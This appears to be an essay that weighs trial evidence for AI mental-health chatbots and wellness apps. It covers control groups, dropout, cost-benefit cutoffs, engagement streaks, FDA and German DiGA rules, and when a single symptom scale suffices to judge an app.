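Yesil (2026), in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, reports a trial in which giving new and expectant mothers a chatbot didn't reduce anxiety or depression over a year. Shroff (2026), in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*, reports that about one woman in eight has depressive symptoms around childbirth. An app offered to every new mother will therefore mostly reach women with few depressive symptoms to reduce.

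Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, summarizes a meta-analysis of 20 trials of generative AI. The apps reduced depression by an average of 0.21 SD, but a stricter calculation couldn't rule out zero effect, and the effect on anxiety wasn't significant. Fourteen of the trials had a high risk of bias, and only two had a low risk. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a meta-analysis of trials with young people, found a pooled effect on depression of 0.43 SD for chatbots of all kinds, but its estimate for generative chatbots alone was too imprecise to be significant.

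Some of the confusion comes from the choice of comparison group. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that people with depression had 51% fewer symptoms on average after using Therabot. That is a before-and-after figure, and people who sign up for a trial when they feel awful often feel better a month later anyway. In *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent*, patients waiting for therapy in London either got an app called Wysa or didn't. Their depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with the app and 2.59 without it. If the company had followed only its own users, it could have credited Wysa with the whole change.

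Some companies study only their own users. The Hemingway Report's *Reflections on Slingshot's Real World Study* criticizes a study of the app Ash for having no control group, when 36% of users were on psychiatric medication and 24% were seeing a therapist.

A control group can also get worse. In the Kai trial, depression scores fell by 0.9 points with the app and rose by 1.0 on the waitlist, so about half of the app's advantage came from the waitlist group getting worse. That still counts as a benefit if the app protected students through a hard few months. But being told to wait may be discouraging, and if so, the comparison overstates the app's benefit.

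Developers can reply that a waitlist is the realistic alternative, since Mexico has one psychiatrist per 100,000 people and most of the women Mindsurf could reach would otherwise get no care. This is a good argument for offering the app, but it does little to show that the therapy in it has any effect, given that ordinary ChatGPT did about as well as the specialized chatbot in the trial by Kuta and colleagues.

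Angelucci and colleagues also checked whether women were saying what the researchers hoped to hear. They told a random subset the study's main hypothesis, and the effects were no larger in that group, which makes their result more believable than most. But the experts they surveyed beforehand had predicted an improvement of only 0.12 SD at two months, and the trial found 0.32. Either the experts underrated such apps or this trial came out unusually well, and we would need a replication to know which.

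### People who leave

Among students who began the Kai trial with a score of 10 or above on the PHQ-9 depression scale, 46% of those using the app scored below 10 after twelve weeks, compared with 26% of those in group therapy and 14% of those on the waitlist. Three months later, the figures were 51% for the app and 37% for the waitlist, and the difference was no longer statistically clear.

Only 57 of the 99 app users and 83 of the 128 waitlisted students in this group answered the later survey. If everyone who was missing still scored 10 or above, 29% of app users and 24% of waitlisted students would have dropped below 10. If everyone missing had dropped below 10, the figures would be 72% and 59%. If all the missing app users still scored 10 or above and all the missing waitlisted students had dropped below 10, the waitlist would have done better, with 59% against 29%. That last case is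 unlikely, but the data can't exclude it.

The Mindsurf trial had a better response rate, with 82% of women answering at six months. About two-thirds of the Flourish students completed all four surveys. In the Wysa trial, 30 of the 76 patients dropped out of contact, leaving too few to say much about whether the app helped.

### Turning a cutoff into money

Cutoffs are especially tempting for adding up benefits. Angelucci and colleagues found that Mindsurf reduced the share of women with at least moderate depression by 12 percentage points. They multiplied this by half a year and by 0.396, a standard weight for how disabling moderate depression is, to get about 0.024 years of healthy life per woman. At $100,000 per healthy year, that is worth nearly $2,400, or about 400 times the app's $6 cost.

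This calculation treats a woman who goes from 10 to 9 as if she had gone from moderate depression to full health. Since the average fall was 1.6 points, many of the women who crossed the cutoff probably ended only slightly below it. The method also counts no benefit for a woman who goes from 20 to 12. The researchers' simpler estimate is that fewer missed workdays were worth about $35 per woman, nearly six times the cost. I would put more weight on that estimate, but I may be favoring it because the number is smaller.

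### Streaks and other reasons to open the app

Flourish rewards its users with badges and streaks and sends reminders to those who opt in. Developers defend such features by arguing that people have to use an app before it can help them, and that good habits take practice. Among students who used Kai, those who sent more messages improved more, which seems to support this argument, though students who were improving may also have been more willing to keep writing.

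To test whether more use brought more benefit, the Mindsurf researchers randomly extended access after three months for half of the women who had the app. These women went on to use it for 68 minutes more in total than the others, an increase of 39%, but got no additional benefit. Fewer than 10% of women with the app were still using it at six months, yet most of the improvement in mental health remained. The women had apparently learned things they could do without the app, such as keeping a sleep routine or writing down their thoughts.

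This means a fall in use can be a sign of success. It also means a company paid by monthly subscription earns most from the users who need the app longest. Angelucci and colleagues similarly argue that private companies may capture only a fraction of the value they create if users benefit early but revenue comes late. A streak is a cheap way for the company to earn more without helping the user.

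None of these trials tested streaks separately, so nobody knows whether they do harm. The obvious worry is that an app will get the nurse to pick up her phone when she should be asleep. In the Mexican trial, 37% of sessions began between 9 p.m. and 6 a.m., but that may be when people most need help, and the women with the app slept slightly longer on average. A company could find out whether streaks harm its own users by turning them off for a random group and comparing symptoms, rather than time spent in the app, between users with and without streaks.

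### What regulators ask for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides how to regulate an app largely by what the company says it is for. An app sold to treat depression or insomnia is a medical device. For software that delivers behavioural therapy for a psychiatric disorder, the FDA requires clinical data validating the therapy as the software delivers it. In practice, companies run trials with patients who have the disorder and measure its symptoms. An app sold to help people relax or sleep better usually counts as a low-risk "general wellness" product, and the FDA doesn't ask for a trial.

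Germany's scheme for digital health applications (DiGA) lets doctors prescribe listed apps, which public health insurers pay for. The company has to name the diagnoses its app is for and show a positive effect on the care of those patients. This effect can be a medical benefit, such as milder illness or better quality of life, or an improvement in how patients get care and manage their condition. Companies can apply for a provisional listing while they collect the evidence.

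Both regulators therefore tie the evidence to a condition, though the German rules leave more room for outcomes other than symptoms. Neither requires an app to make people more satisfied with their lives. This is reasonable for a treatment, since antibiotics don't have to meet that standard either. Oddly, these rules let a company make a vaguer promise with less evidence. If its app fails to treat insomnia in a trial, the company can often still sell the same app in the United States as a way to feel more rested.

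### When one scale will do

A symptom scale is probably enough to judge an app by if four conditions hold:

1. The users have the problem that the scale measures, badly enough for their scores to fall by a meaningful amount, and they want help with it.
2. The company claims only that the app reduces this problem.
3. The app takes little time and is unlikely to displace anything important, or an earlier trial with broader measures found no harm.
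4. The company compares users with a similar group who didn't get the app, and hasn't trained the app to raise the score.

A sleep app can meet all of these. Suppose the nurse scores 18 on the Insomnia Severity Index, a seven-question scale from 0 to 28 on which 15 or more indicates clinical insomnia, and the app lowers her score to 7. The scale also covers some of her functioning, because it includes a question about how much poor sleep interferes with her day. If the app consists of a few weeks of exercises and the company claims only that it treats insomnia, the company doesn't need to measure whether she finds her life meaningful. It should check that the scale works for people who sleep by day, because a nurse woken at noon by roadworks may score like someone with insomnia. It might also add a question about how often she sees other people, in case the new routine makes her miss her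 weekly lunch with her sister.

The same result wouldn't justify telling her that the app will improve her life. Angelucci and colleagues mention a trial in India in which sleep aids and encouragement gave low-income adults 27 more minutes of sleep a night. Pedro Bessone and the other economists who ran the trial detected no effect of the extra sleep on well-being or productivity.

A general well-being coach fails the first two conditions and often the third. Its users want different things, many of them start near the bottom of any symptom scale, and the company hopes they will stay for years. *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*, in Psychiatric News, reports that the researchers who tested Kai think conversational AI is probably best suited to a more modest role, in early intervention or alongside other care. A company that wants to promise more than that needs more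 than one measure. It could choose a broad measure for all users and announce it before the trial, then also judge the coach by the PHQ-9 for users who score 10 or above on it at the start.

For everyone else, the PHQ-9 would serve as a limit. If the nurse's score rose from 2 to 9 over six months of coaching, it would still be below the cutoff, but the company ought to find out why it rose.
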